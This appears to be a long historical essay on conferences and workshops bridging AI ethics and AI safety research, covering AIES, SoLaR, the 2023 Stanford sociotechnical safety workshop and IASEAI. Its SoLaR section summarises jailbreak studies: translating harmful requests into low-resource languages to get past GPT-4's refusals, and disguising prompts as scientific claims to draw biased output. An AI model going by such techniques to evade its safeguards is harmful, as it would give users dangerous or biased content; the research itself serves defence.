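The organisers' public statements do not mention a decision to move away from safety. The welcome to the *Proceedings of the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2019) expressed the hope that AI would develop in a way that is "safe and beneficial for everyone". In 2025 the conference chairs described a community that studies "the impact of AI systems on humans, societies, and the world more generally", which could include either ethics or safety research. The registration page (AAAI, 2026) was narrower, listing trustworthiness, fairness, privacy, governance and human-AI interaction but not safety.

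Other researchers now treat the conference as an ethics venue. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of 3,555 papers included 833 AIES papers in its AI ethics sample. That is reasonable for a large collection in which more than nine in ten papers are not about safety, but it means Carey's paper is classified as ethics.

### Safety under other names

The same programme can also be read as evidence that AIES still publishes plenty of safety research, and that outsiders miss it because of the conference's name. The 2025 paper on goal drift supports this reading. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author, runs Apollo Research, one of the groups that later placed evaluators inside OpenAI. Much of the last paper session of 2025, "Risk Management", would have been useful to an engineer trying to keep an AI product under control. It covered guardrails, incidents involving generative AI, and how much access audio models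 should have.

This reading is right about the reliability of systems already in use, which is part of AI safety, but less convincing about more capable future systems. No paper accepted in 2025 mentions superintelligence, existential risk or catastrophe in its title. None accepted in 2018 did either, but that year's opening night covered superhuman intelligence, and the winners of the main prize spoke about an AI race.

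Some speakers at AIES saw the growth of AI safety elsewhere as a threat to their field. In a 2025 keynote, the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem argued that AI ethics risked "disappearing off the radar". She said a turn towards technical solutions after 2021 had shifted the language of responsible AI "from ethics to safety, and from harm to risk". She wanted ethics to be a continuing process of reasoning about how societies can thrive with AI, with less emphasis on regulating the technology itself.

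The four keynotes in Malmö in October 2026 covered threats to human rights, AI in the Nordic public sector, the limits of responsible AI, and what AI researchers could learn from 25 years of computer security (Smith, 2026, *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?*). Tadayoshi Kohno, who gave the security talk, had co-written a 2025 AIES paper with Caliskan on how biased AI-generated images affect people's own biases.

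## Workshops at machine learning conferences, 2019 to 2025

AI ethics and AI safety researchers have met at AIES, a conference with published proceedings, and at one-day workshops that volunteers run alongside large machine learning conferences. FAT/ML began as one of these workshops in 2014, and safety researchers relied on workshops to present their work in 2016. From 2019, some organisers tried to bring both groups together. The longest of these series, Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), has met three times and accepted 156 papers.

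### How a workshop comes about

To propose a workshop, a few researchers send the conference a subject, a timetable and a list of speakers, most of whom have already agreed to come. Workshop chairs then choose among the proposals. For its December 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid proposals and accepted 102. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted 44 of 247. Its workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette (2026), wrote in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that about 70 of the proposals would have made great workshops and that their final choices partly reflected personal taste.

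The successful organisers publish a call for papers, recruit reviewers and run the workshop. Under SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025), papers could be up to five pages long, and at least two reviewers read each one without knowing who wrote it. SoLaR published no formal proceedings, so authors could submit the same work to a main conference at the same time.

A conference workshop is an inexpensive way to mix communities because the host conference provides the room and much of the audience. A fairness researcher can present unfinished work and still submit it to FAccT, and a safety researcher already at NeurIPS can hear that presentation without another trip. SoLaR also accepted papers on policy or philosophy that had already appeared in journals.

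Workshops are a weak way to keep AI ethics and AI safety researchers together. A workshop has no members or permanent staff, and its organisers have to compete for a place each year. Even a successful series can lose its place, since Neu and Paquette sometimes had to choose between a workshop's previous organisers and a new group with the same topic. An informal five-page paper also counts for little when an academic applies for a job. A workshop's ideas last longer if a standing organisation takes them up, as the Partnership on AI did when it drew on its 2020 NeurIPS workshop for its white paper on publishing AI research.

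### Minding the Gap

"Minding the Gap: Between Fairness and Ethics" took place at NeurIPS on 13 December 2019. The organisers described fairness, ethics and safety as separate "frames" for discussing the effects of AI in their abstract on NeurIPS's *Minding the Gap* page. Researchers in each frame drew on a different mix of mathematics, philosophy, law and social science, and misunderstood each other partly because they used the same words differently. "Bias", for example, could mean errors in an individual's decisions, as Owain Evans had used it at Asilomar, or unequal treatment of groups.

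The organisers of Minding the Gap wanted to move beyond the "toy" problems used in ethics, safety and fairness. Their example for ethics was the trolley problem, about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, and for safety it was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. For fairness they gave algorithmic risk scoring, which was an odd choice because courts were using such scores on real defendants.

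The deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio gave the only talk on the schedule, which also included five panels, an interview with Meredith Whittaker, and a 15-minute "spectrogram", usually an exercise in which people stand along a line to show how much they agree with a statement. The panels covered approaches to understanding AI, ways to detect and document its effects, responsibility, global implications and solutions.

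Most of the 22 people on the schedule worked on the social effects of AI or campaigned about them. They included Madeleine Clare Elish and Joshua Kroll, who had both contributed to the 2019 work on verifiable claims, and Fabian Rogers, a Brooklyn tenant who had fought his landlord's plan to install facial recognition. Apparently none of them worked mainly on controlling advanced AI at the time, though Bengio later became prominent on that subject. The abstract presented safety as one of three equal frames, but the title left it out, and few safety researchers would have recognised the programme as part of their field.

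The organisers planned to include contributed talks on algorithmic approaches to fairness and safety, but none appears on the schedule. The website has no papers or report, and there is no sign that the workshop met again.

### Language models as a common subject

In 2016, fairness researchers studied risk scores and safety researchers studied game-playing agents. Few people had a reason to study both. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because both communities began studying the same chatbots, and often the same stage of the chatbots' training.

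A developer first trains a language model to predict text, and then usually adjusts it using people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses. The developer trains a second model to predict which response people prefer, and uses its scores as the reward when training the language model. Safety researchers had developed the technique partly to specify goals that nobody could write down. Because the technique relies on raters' judgements, fairness researchers could ask who the raters were.

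Ethics and safety researchers cared about toxic output for different reasons. An ethics researcher might study which people a model insulted, while a safety researcher might use insults as a convenient test of whether developers could control a model at all.

Research on chatbot refusals brought AI ethics and AI safety closer together. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but jailbreaks can defeat this training. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, won the best paper prize at the first SoLaR. The three researchers translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, and GPT-4 gave answers that could help the user do harm 79% of the time. Translating into more widely used languages worked much less often. Developers' neglect of low-resource languages had mainly been unfair to their speakers,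 but it became a security problem for every user because anyone with a free translation program could exploit it.

A jailbreak can also cause biased output. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language*, a paper at the 2025 SoLaR workshop, reported that models produced more biased and toxic text when a request misrepresented psychological studies as evidence that stereotypes are beneficial.

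Developers also had to decide whose values a model should follow, a question that Patrick Lin had thought the Asilomar participants neglected. At SoLaR in 2025, Samway, Mihalcea and Jin tested 11 models on 1,152 invented conflicts over human rights, in eight languages. The models endorsed limits on economic, social and cultural rights more often than limits on civil and political rights, and endorsed limits more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian. An alignment researcher could read the difference between languages as inconsistent model behavior, while an ethics researcher could read it as unequal treatment of people who use different languages.

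### Who organised SoLaR and who spoke

Twelve people organised the first SoLaR, which met at NeurIPS on 16 December 2023, according to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023). About half worked on AI safety, including David Krueger of Cambridge and Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic. Su Lin Blodgett of Microsoft Research was the only one known mainly for work on bias. Krueger and five of the others returned in 2024, but Blodgett did not. The six newcomers included Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language and social bias, and Yejin Choi, who studies how machines handle moral judgements. The 2025 home page does not name the organisers.

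In NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), the organisers of the 2024 workshop said they wanted dialogue between "the AI safety and FATE" communities, and between technical and policy researchers.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host conference | NeurIPS | NeurIPS | Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) |
| Invited speakers | Diyi Yang, Deborah Raji, Anton Korinek, Yejin Choi, Andy Zou, Owain Evans | Been Kim, Zico Kolter, Rida Qadri, Peter Henderson, Hannah Rose Kirk | Yulia Tsvetkov, David Duvenaud, Golnoosh Farnadi |
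| Accepted papers | 60 | 71 | 25 |

The programme included both communities every year. In 2023 Raji spoke about measuring real-world harm, and Zou about jailbreaks that work on many models. In 2024 Kolter spoke about how well models withstand attacks, and Qadri about AI and cultural diversity. In 2025 SoLaR had one speaker known for fairness research, Farnadi. Duvenaud's talk there, "Alignment is Not Enough", combined a safety researcher's interest in what happens after AGI with an older worry about states and institutions seeking power.

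SoLaR's format in 2023 gave people more chance to hear each other than AIES had in 2018, when each hour ended with a panel of speakers on one subject. SoLaR used one set of rooms all day. A five-minute talk on aligning AI assistants with the norms of a group came just before one on detecting subtle misogyny, and Evans spoke immediately afterwards. But there were only 90 minutes for the posters, enough for a visitor to spend a minute and a half on each of the 60 papers.

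SoLaR's 2024 panel addressed a disagreement over whether it is socially responsible to keep trying to build more capable, general-purpose models. The workshop's website listed the panellists as Bengio, by then a leading voice on catastrophic risk, Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, and Jeff Clune, a machine learning researcher. An hour's discussion lets panellists answer one another directly, but it does not commit them to the joint work that critical bridging also requires.

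### The call and the papers

The call for papers listed bias and exclusion, privacy, safety and alignment, auditing, and transparency together. It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models from the 2021 FAccT conference, and a paper defining reward hacking.

In 2024 and 2025 SoLaR divided submissions into a technical track, for experiments, algorithms and mathematics, and a sociotechnical track, for subjects such as economics, law and philosophy. Each track had its own reviewers. SoLaR's organizers wrote in the 2024 call for papers that a paper suitable for FAccT or AIES would also suit the sociotechnical track. Because the tracks were divided by method rather than community, the same reviewers could handle experiments on gender bias and on jailbreaks, but a lawyer and an engineer were less likely to review each other's work.

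The table sorts the papers of 2023 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts, using this rule:

- **Safety:** alignment, jailbreaks, harmful output, removing unwanted knowledge from a model, and risks from agents or more capable models.
- **Ethics:** bias, stereotypes, how data represents people, and social or environmental costs.
- **Both:** papers that join a subject from each of those lists.
- **Inner workings:** papers mainly about a model's internal components, whatever their purpose.
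- **Privacy and origin of text:** data leaks, impersonation, watermarks, citation and detection of AI writing.
- **Other:** reliability, regulation, outside evaluation, particular applications and general abilities.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 17 (28%) | 8 (32%) |
| Ethics | 12 (20%) | 4 (16%) |
| Both | 6 (10%) | 4 (16%) |
| Inner workings | 9 (15%) | 0 |
| Privacy and origin of text | 7 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
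| Other | 9 (15%) | 7 (28%) |

Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers in both years, but neither community was marginal. The 2025 AIES programme was far more lopsided, with only about 7% of its titles concerning safety.

These figures are weak evidence of drift. A single paper made up 4% of the 2025 programme, so the small changes in the first three rows mean little. Safety researchers also do much of the research on models' inner workings, and counting it as safety would turn that subject's slight rise into a fall, from 43% of the papers in 2023 to 32% in 2025.

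Safety researchers played a large part in convening both Asilomar and SoLaR, but SoLaR attracted far more work on fairness. SoLaR's open call probably explains much of the difference, because it let people outside the organisers' circle submit work. The subject also helped, since any researcher who had found bias in a language model had something to submit.

At least one of the 2023 papers was also a collaboration between people from both sides. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* had ten authors, including Markus Anderljung, who studies the governance of advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's bias bounty. The paper lists what outsiders need to examine a company's models properly: access, a searching attitude, effort in proportion to the risks, independence, resources and expertise.

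### A hidden vote in the training data

*Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, also from 2023, shows how one result could be useful to both communities. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when raters disagree for reasons the training data does not record. This "hidden context" could be a rater's values, a careless mistake or the instructions they received.

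They proved that standard preference learning, including RLHF, then combines the ratings using a voting rule called the Borda count, whether or not the developers know of it. The rule gives an option one point each time it ranks above another option in somebody's ranking.

Suppose 100 raters compare three chatbot responses to a question about mixing medicines, and they see every pair equally often. Sixty of them rank a plain answer first, an answer with a warning second, and a refusal last. The other 40 rank the answer with a warning first, the refusal second, and the plain answer last. The last column shows what happens if the 60 pretend to like the answer with a warning least.

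| Response | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total | Total if the 60 misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Answer with a warning | 60 | 80 | 140 | 80 |
| Refusal | 0 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

If all the raters are honest, the chatbot learns to give the warning, although a majority prefers the plain answer. That may be a sensible compromise, but nobody chose the rule that produced it. The 60 who prefer the plain answer can get it by misreporting their preferences, so they have a reason to lie.

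The count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. If the plain answer would slightly please the 60 but put some of the 40 in hospital, a method that added up gains and losses would give the danger more weight. A fairness researcher could use the proof to ask which groups lose when a developer merges everyone's ratings into one score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the scoring model should instead learn a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that raters disagree. For example, if a developer tells some raters to judge helpfulness and others to judge harm, instructions for making a bomb might score well with the first group and badly with the second. The range would reveal this conflict, which an average would hide, and a cautious chatbot could then avoid the response. In their experiments, this method made chatbots significantly less vulnerable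 to jailbreaks, which gave safety researchers a practical reason to care about differences among raters.

Like Hadfield-Menell's earlier AIES paper on contract law, this paper drew on social science, specifically voting theory, but it also gave engineers something to test.

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues used social theory to approach the same problem. They argued that "alignment" is an empty signifier, a word that people can all support because each gives it a different meaning. They wanted researchers to specify which aspects of a model's behaviour matter, how those aspects are defined, and who defines them. They offered no proof or new training method, but they made explicit a choice that is implicit in the Borda count.

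### Different titles, different crowds

Other organisers used narrower titles and calls. The speakers and topics suggest that each attracted a different mix of people.

| Meeting | What the organisers asked for | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Workshop, NeurIPS 2022 | Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, with prizes for discussing existential risk | Safety and robustness researchers |
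| Responsible Language Models (ReLM), AAAI 2024 | Bias, privacy, explainability, robustness, uncertainty and policy | Fairness and language researchers, with doctors and lawyers |
| What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?, FAccT 2024 | Participation in redefining AI safety | Ethics researchers and social scientists |

The organisers of the 2022 workshop posted their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), on the web forum LessWrong. They believed the workshop was the first at a leading machine learning conference to emphasise existential risk. They offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 to authors who explained how their work related to that risk. Authors seeking the second kind of prize had to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or strategies for reducing it. A fairness researcher could have submitted a paper on robustness but would have had little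 to write about existential risk.

The call was still broad enough for machine learning researchers who did not consider themselves part of the safety community. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, robustness meant designing systems to withstand attacks and unusual situations, a long-established subject. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh, who worked on topics such as unfamiliar data, attacks on models and robots' interactions with people.

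The same year, other researchers organised a NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning (TSRML, 2022). They acknowledged that some of the workshop's topics overlapped with those of robustness workshops, but argued that robustness workshops did not directly address machine learning's effects on society. People at the same conference could therefore discuss attacks on models as a safety problem in one room and as a social problem in another, an arrangement similar to compartmentalised coexistence.

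ReLM met in Vancouver on 26 February 2024, ten weeks after the first SoLaR. The Association for Computational Linguistics posted the workshop's call, *AAAI Workshop on Responsible Language Model (ReLM) 2024*, on its website. The organisers hoped to bring language researchers together with "fairness specialists" and experts from health care, media and law. Their detailed list of topics included bias in data, user consent and attacks on models, but not alignment or existential risk. Faiza Khan Khattak, one of the workshop's two contacts, had co-written two SoLaR papers on bias. Fairness researchers could thus move easily between the two workshops, but someone working on deceptive models would have found much less on their subject at ReLM.

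The FAccT session that June had "AI safety" in its title. According to Stone's *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?*, Andrew Smart and the other session leaders aimed to widen the discussion of AI safety beyond alignment and existential risk. Smart had been on a panel at Minding the Gap. The session drew on studies of labour and on systems safety engineering, which traces accidents to the whole system of people, rules and machines. If a hospital's AI system missed a dangerous drug interaction, this approach would cover both the model's error and the understaffing that left nobody with time to check it.

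The session therefore translated safety into the terms of the FAccT community, which could help its members work on the subject. But safety researchers who cared most about alignment might have felt more like its subject than its intended audience. FAccT classed some of its 2024 tutorials as "translation" between disciplines, so the conference had room for such efforts. The Stanford meeting of November 2023, described by Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), had the same phrase in its title but also set out to include safety researchers.

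### What continued and what stopped

SoLaR moved from NeurIPS to COLM in 2025 and met in Montreal on 10 October. It accepted 25 papers, about a third as many as the year before. COLM is smaller than NeurIPS, so the drop does not show that researchers lost interest.

NeurIPS had another workshop on almost the same subject in 2025. ResponsibleFM (2025), on "socially responsible and trustworthy foundation models", met in Mexico City and covered fairness, accountability, transparency and safety. Diyi Yang, who gave the opening talk at the first SoLaR, also spoke there (Yang 2025, *Keynote*). A new group started ResponsibleFM instead of continuing the existing series, and the two workshops may have competed for papers.

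None of SoLaR, ResponsibleFM and the ML Safety Workshop is on the 2026 list of NeurIPS or ICML workshops. The lists do not show whether their organisers applied and were rejected or stopped applying. ReLM's only known meeting was in 2024.

Competition from newer subjects is one likely reason. Neu and Paquette counted at least 60 ICML proposals with some variation of "agentic AI" in the title and could accept only a few. One accepted workshop, "Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond", ran for the second time at ICML in July 2026 and will run for the third at NeurIPS in December. Many safety researchers are interested in agent security, but the workshop's title gives fairness researchers less reason to attend than SoLaR's did.

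Other 2026 workshops cover some of the topics that SoLaR combined. NeurIPS accepted one on child safety and another on the security of language models. ICML had workshops on technical AI governance, AI as a cultural technology, and pluralistic alignment, which concerns how to build systems for people with different values.

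## The 2023 Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety

On 16 and 17 November 2023, a month before the first SoLaR workshop, 25 researchers presented or discussed 12 papers on sociotechnical AI safety at Stanford University. The field studies AI systems together with the people, institutions and practices around them. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who ran the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab at the Australian National University, organised the workshop with two Stanford centres, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society and the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The lab and the two centres supported the workshop, and its programme listed no outside sponsor.

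In their workshop report, which Stanford HAI published in July 2024, César Valenzuela and Jacqueline Harding described a meeting that put safety researchers "in conversation" with FATE researchers. The announcement on the Stanford HAI website focused instead on people who already shared an approach. The organisers wanted to gather leading practitioners of the sociotechnical approach and "crystallize it".

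Each paper got an hour, and a discussant opened the conversation. There were no parallel sessions over the two days, so fairness researchers would also hear talks on other subjects. Discussants often came from the other community, or from the kind of organisation the speaker was criticising. Stanford HAI's *November 16 Agenda* pairs Marie-Therese Png of Oxford, who spoke about the concentration of corporate and political power, with Yonadav Shavit of OpenAI. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford complained in his abstract that outsiders could say "astonishingly little" about the data and computing power behind GPT-4, and his discussant, Tyna Eloundou, also worked at OpenAI.

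### Who set the subjects

The table sorts the 13 speakers by the interests in their biographies on Stanford HAI's *Speakers* page. Several could reasonably go in a neighbouring row.

| Main interest | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Ethics and social effects of AI | Shazeda Ahmed, Rishi Bommasani, Deep Ganguli, Nahema Marchal, Marie-Therese Png, Shalaleh Rismani |
| Both ethics and safety or alignment | Shiri Dori-Hacohen, Iason Gabriel, Tegan Maharaj, Mark Riedl, Irene Solaiman |
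| Alignment | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Nathan Lambert |

Lambert studied RLHF and came to criticise its assumptions. That leaves Hadfield-Menell as the only speaker clearly from the safety community. None of the biographies mentions catastrophic or existential risk, although Dori-Hacohen had won a prize for risk analysis at the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop.

Safety researchers were more prominent among the discussants, who included Shavit, Alan Chan and Julian Michael. The discussants could challenge a paper, but the speakers had chosen the questions it addressed.

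### Studying the safety community in front of it

Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA who had previously worked at AI Now and Upturn, spoke first. Her paper examined how AI safety had become a close-knit community with its own forums, forecasts and prizes. In the abstract, she and her colleagues wrote that understanding this culture was "crucial to evaluating" the community's claims about AI. The discussant, Chan of the Mila research institute in Montreal, was a member of that community who worked on risks from AI agents and later helped to organise SoLaR.

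Participants pointed out that rapid progress in AI had turned many safety researchers' attention to the next five to ten years, although outsiders often associate the field with distant catastrophes. They also noted that people within each community disagree about methods and priorities. Ahmed, who was studying the safety community critically, suggested that FATE researchers could learn from how well it had organised itself.

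Valenzuela and Harding summarise the talks and the audience's questions, but not the discussants' replies. The pairing is good evidence that the organisers wanted disagreement, but it is unknown whether Chan disputed anything.

### A hazard analysis of an image generator

Rismani opened the second day. She was a doctoral student at McGill University and Mila and had co-founded an AI ethics consultancy. Stanford HAI's *November 17 Agenda* lists Michael, an alignment researcher at New York University, as her discussant. Rismani proposed adapting System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a systems safety method that engineers use on aircraft, nuclear power plants and other complex systems. In such systems, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

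Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, had already tried the method on a product that generates images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems. Their analysis of how a company prepares the training data went roughly as follows:

1. **Identify the losses and hazards.** A loss is damage to something that people value. The artists and developers valued creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a loss, such as training data that contains harmful images or represents too few kinds of people.
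2. **Draw who controls what.** The responsible AI team sets requirements for the product team. The product team designs filters and chooses their thresholds, and the filters remove data. Information about the results should travel back up.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analyst asks what would happen if someone omitted it, did it wrongly or did it at the wrong time. Rismani and colleagues found 22 possibilities. In one, the responsible AI team sends its requirements too late for the product team to build the filters.
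4. **Explain how each could happen.** The analyst looks for causes such as missing feedback or a mistaken idea of how the system works, and writes safety requirements to prevent them. In this case, the company might forbid training to begin until both teams have approved the filters.

A fairness test on the finished model might show that it drew demeaning stereotypes, but would not show that a late message between two teams was the cause.

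Rismani and colleagues also used an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, which examines a process one step at a time. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also delete new English words, including those used by particular social groups. Artists from those groups might then find the product less useful. Only STPA uncovered the late requirements. Unlike STPA, the older method scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. A team that has found 22 unsafe actions with STPA therefore needs another way to decide which to fix first.

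Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) developed the ideas of the Stanford talk further in *From Silos to Systems*. One of their cases was a Dutch system that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Officially, the model only advises the doctor, who makes the decision. But if the hospital makes doctors use the system, its alarms begin to constrain their decisions, and the model moves from the bottom of the control diagram towards the top. A safety researcher would recognise this as a loss of human control, and an ethics researcher would recognise it as an employer putting pressure on its staff.

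At Stanford, participants asked whether the method could deal with deliberate harm. Rismani thought a security framework would usually suit such cases better. The method also assumes that people have some control over the system and already know which losses they care about, so it is harder to apply to a chatbot that can discuss anything. The assumption of control is the main difficulty for researchers who worry about highly capable AI, because they want to know what happens when a system escapes control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini later similarly argued that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to harm from autonomous AI agents.

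### Why leaving people out can harm them

Hadfield-Menell, of MIT, argued that a well-known result in safety research was also a reason to include more people. He and Simon Zhuang had modelled a person who cares about several independent things but can include only some of them in a machine's goal. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine that keeps optimising this incomplete goal eventually leaves the person worse off than if it had not optimised at all. The machine does this by taking value from whatever the goal omits. At Stanford he kept the mathematics but reinterpreted each omitted item as what mattered to a person the designers had ignored.

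Suppose a hospital divides 100 staff hours equally between appointments and interpreting. It then installs a scheduling system that is rewarded only for appointments. The system moves all the interpreting hours to appointments, leaving patients who need an interpreter worse off than before.

Participants questioned the assumption that the things people care about are independent of one another. In the example, patients without interpreters might start to miss appointments. Cutting interpreting would then lower the system's score, which would count against further cuts. It is an open question how often real systems behave like the model, but the argument gave both communities the same problem to work on.

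Two company projects tried to put inclusion into practice. In one, Marchal and Gabriel of Google DeepMind had held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latino people about how a language model should behave. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. Some in the audience doubted that a leading AI company could make its own rules legitimate this way, especially since its researchers turned the discussions into rules. The speakers acknowledged concerns about companies running democratic projects at all.

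Ganguli described a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a model and proposed their own. A model trained on the most widely supported rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and showed slightly less bias in a standard test. Participants objected that keeping only rules with broad support could favour majorities, a problem the Asilomar organisers had faced with their 90% threshold. Ganguli welcomed the criticism. After Lambert's talk, many participants said that adjusting a model with people's ratings came too late in its development.

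Png wanted affected communities, particularly in poorer countries, to help decide what counts as a risk. Choosing whom to consult was difficult. Limiting the discussion to current users would exclude people who have no access to AI but are affected by it, while a very long consultation could delay justice.

### Arguments over alignment

Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, objected that alignment researchers write as if humanity had one set of desires. She also thought they paid too much attention to AI, since a messaging service such as WhatsApp can do harm with little or no AI in it. She proposed a score from 0 to 1 for the alignment of any two entities, at scales ranging from molecules to the biosphere. Riedl, of Georgia Tech, suggested that systems should follow the norms of the communities they work in, and that they might learn these norms from stories. When participants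 asked who would determine the norms, he said the group that interacts with the system would. His answer did not settle which members of the group would prevail, and he conceded that there was no technical solution for protecting minorities' interests.

Maharaj, of the University of Toronto, wanted to identify neglected risks by simulating how people and AI systems interact, as she had done with contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants saw a use for simulations but worried about turning social concepts into numbers too soon. Their example was intersectionality, the way disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine.

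The research directions in the workshop report mostly extend ethics research. Solaiman, of Hugging Face, wanted better measurements of AI's social effects, including the energy used to manufacture hardware. Bommasani presented an index that rated companies on 100 transparency indicators, and reported that no developer disclosed the effects of its flagship model after release. Participants also wanted a larger role for community advocacy groups. Valenzuela and Harding list no comparable direction on topics such as detecting a model that deceives its developers.

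### What the word "sociotechnical" does to safety

Lazar had made the case for the term that July in *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), written with Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who was also a discussant at Stanford. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. At the workshop, Lazar said that setting goals such as safety requires both deep technical work and an understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power. A reliable method for detecting dangerous behaviour, for instance, does little good if a company's managers have reasons to ignore the result.

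One objection to the term "sociotechnical AI safety" is that it recasts safety as a branch of ethics research. A safety researcher can agree that institutions matter and still think the hardest problem is technical. Nobody knows how to supervise a system much more capable than its supervisors, and consulting more people would not produce a method. The speakers and research directions at the Stanford workshop partly support this objection.

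Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who favour a broad definition of safety, considered the related worry that such a definition would lower the priority of catastrophic risks. They replied that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, though they suspected it would not do the most.

Some ethics researchers disliked the term for the opposite reason. The day before the workshop, Chen (2023) criticised Vice President Kamala Harris in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* for tying AI policy to safety, even though her speech had covered threats to individuals and communities. Chen was policy director of Data & Society, and Meg Young, a researcher there, was a discussant at Stanford. The institute has since adopted the qualified term. Its *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* puts Lazar and Nelson's article first on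 a reading list and notes that the approach has a long history in safety engineering.

The objection is stronger against the Stanford programme than against the idea of sociotechnical AI safety. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, made a sociotechnical case for placing evaluators inside AI companies, based partly on how developers monitor their models.

### How far it bridged the divide

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Hadfield-Menell's discussant, later helped define critical bridging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that in practice it involves structured disagreement, a shared definition of a problem, and joint institutional work such as designing standards or evaluations.

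The discussant format gave participants a structured way to disagree, though a speaker who put catastrophic risk first would have tested it more fully. The workshop did better on problems the two communities shared. Hadfield-Menell showed that excluding people can be an alignment failure, and Rismani's method could trace both a biased image and a dangerous medical error to the same kind of organisational fault. In both cases, each community could contribute something the other lacked.

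There is less evidence of joint institutional work. The MINT Lab website lists papers that Lazar wrote with Bommasani on openly available models (2024), with Chan on infrastructure for AI agents (2025) and with Gabriel on alignment (2026), but he might have worked with them without the workshop. None of the papers sets a standard or an evaluation that both communities agreed to use.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match, but Curtis and colleagues trace most of the discussion behind it to a different meeting, a 2023 workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The agenda makes 15 proposals, including studying AI accidents in their social context and evaluating the reward models used in RLHF. Its 14 authors include Lambert and Michael, as well as the safety researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and David Krueger.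 It leaves out proposals that had little support, so it is a better guide to where the two communities agreed than to where they disagreed.

Soon after the Stanford meeting, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* announced that Lazar and other participants were planning related events. The MINT Lab lists a second workshop of the same name in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024 and a private retreat in Australia in May 2025. Andrew Smart, who had worked on Rismani's image generator study, led the 2024 FAccT session on the subject. Lazar gave a keynote on catastrophic risk, the safety community's main concern, at the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness in February 2024.

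Both a safety donor and a general research funder have supported research on sociotechnical AI safety. *MINT Lab Secures Grant for Sociotechnical AI Safety Research* (Stone) reports that the lab received $480,000 from the Survival and Flourishing donor-advised fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term future. The announcement is undated, so the grant may have come before the workshop. In March 2026 the Canadian research organisation CIFAR awarded more than $1 million to eight projects, according to *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026). These awards have no apparent connection to Stanford.

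In the grant announcement, the lab defined its subject as research from many disciplines on "direct risks caused by AI systems operating without immediate human supervision". This definition is narrower than the Stanford programme. It covers an agent that deletes a company's files, but probably not a risk score that a judge reads before sentencing.

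## The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a membership organisation that held its first two research conferences in Paris, in 2025 and 2026. Its president is Stuart Russell of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. In a sample of the 2026 papers, ethics was nearly as common a subject as safety, but some researchers thought the safety community dominated.

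### A response to stalled diplomacy

In November 2023, two weeks before the Stanford workshop, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Momentum towards cooperation on AI governance then stalled, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI. In May 2024 a steering committee chaired by Russell set out to create "a global civil-society voice for safe and ethical AI", and the association became a nonprofit that November. The founders were therefore responding to weak regulation at least as much as to the divide between researchers, though both groups of researchers had reasons to want stronger rules.

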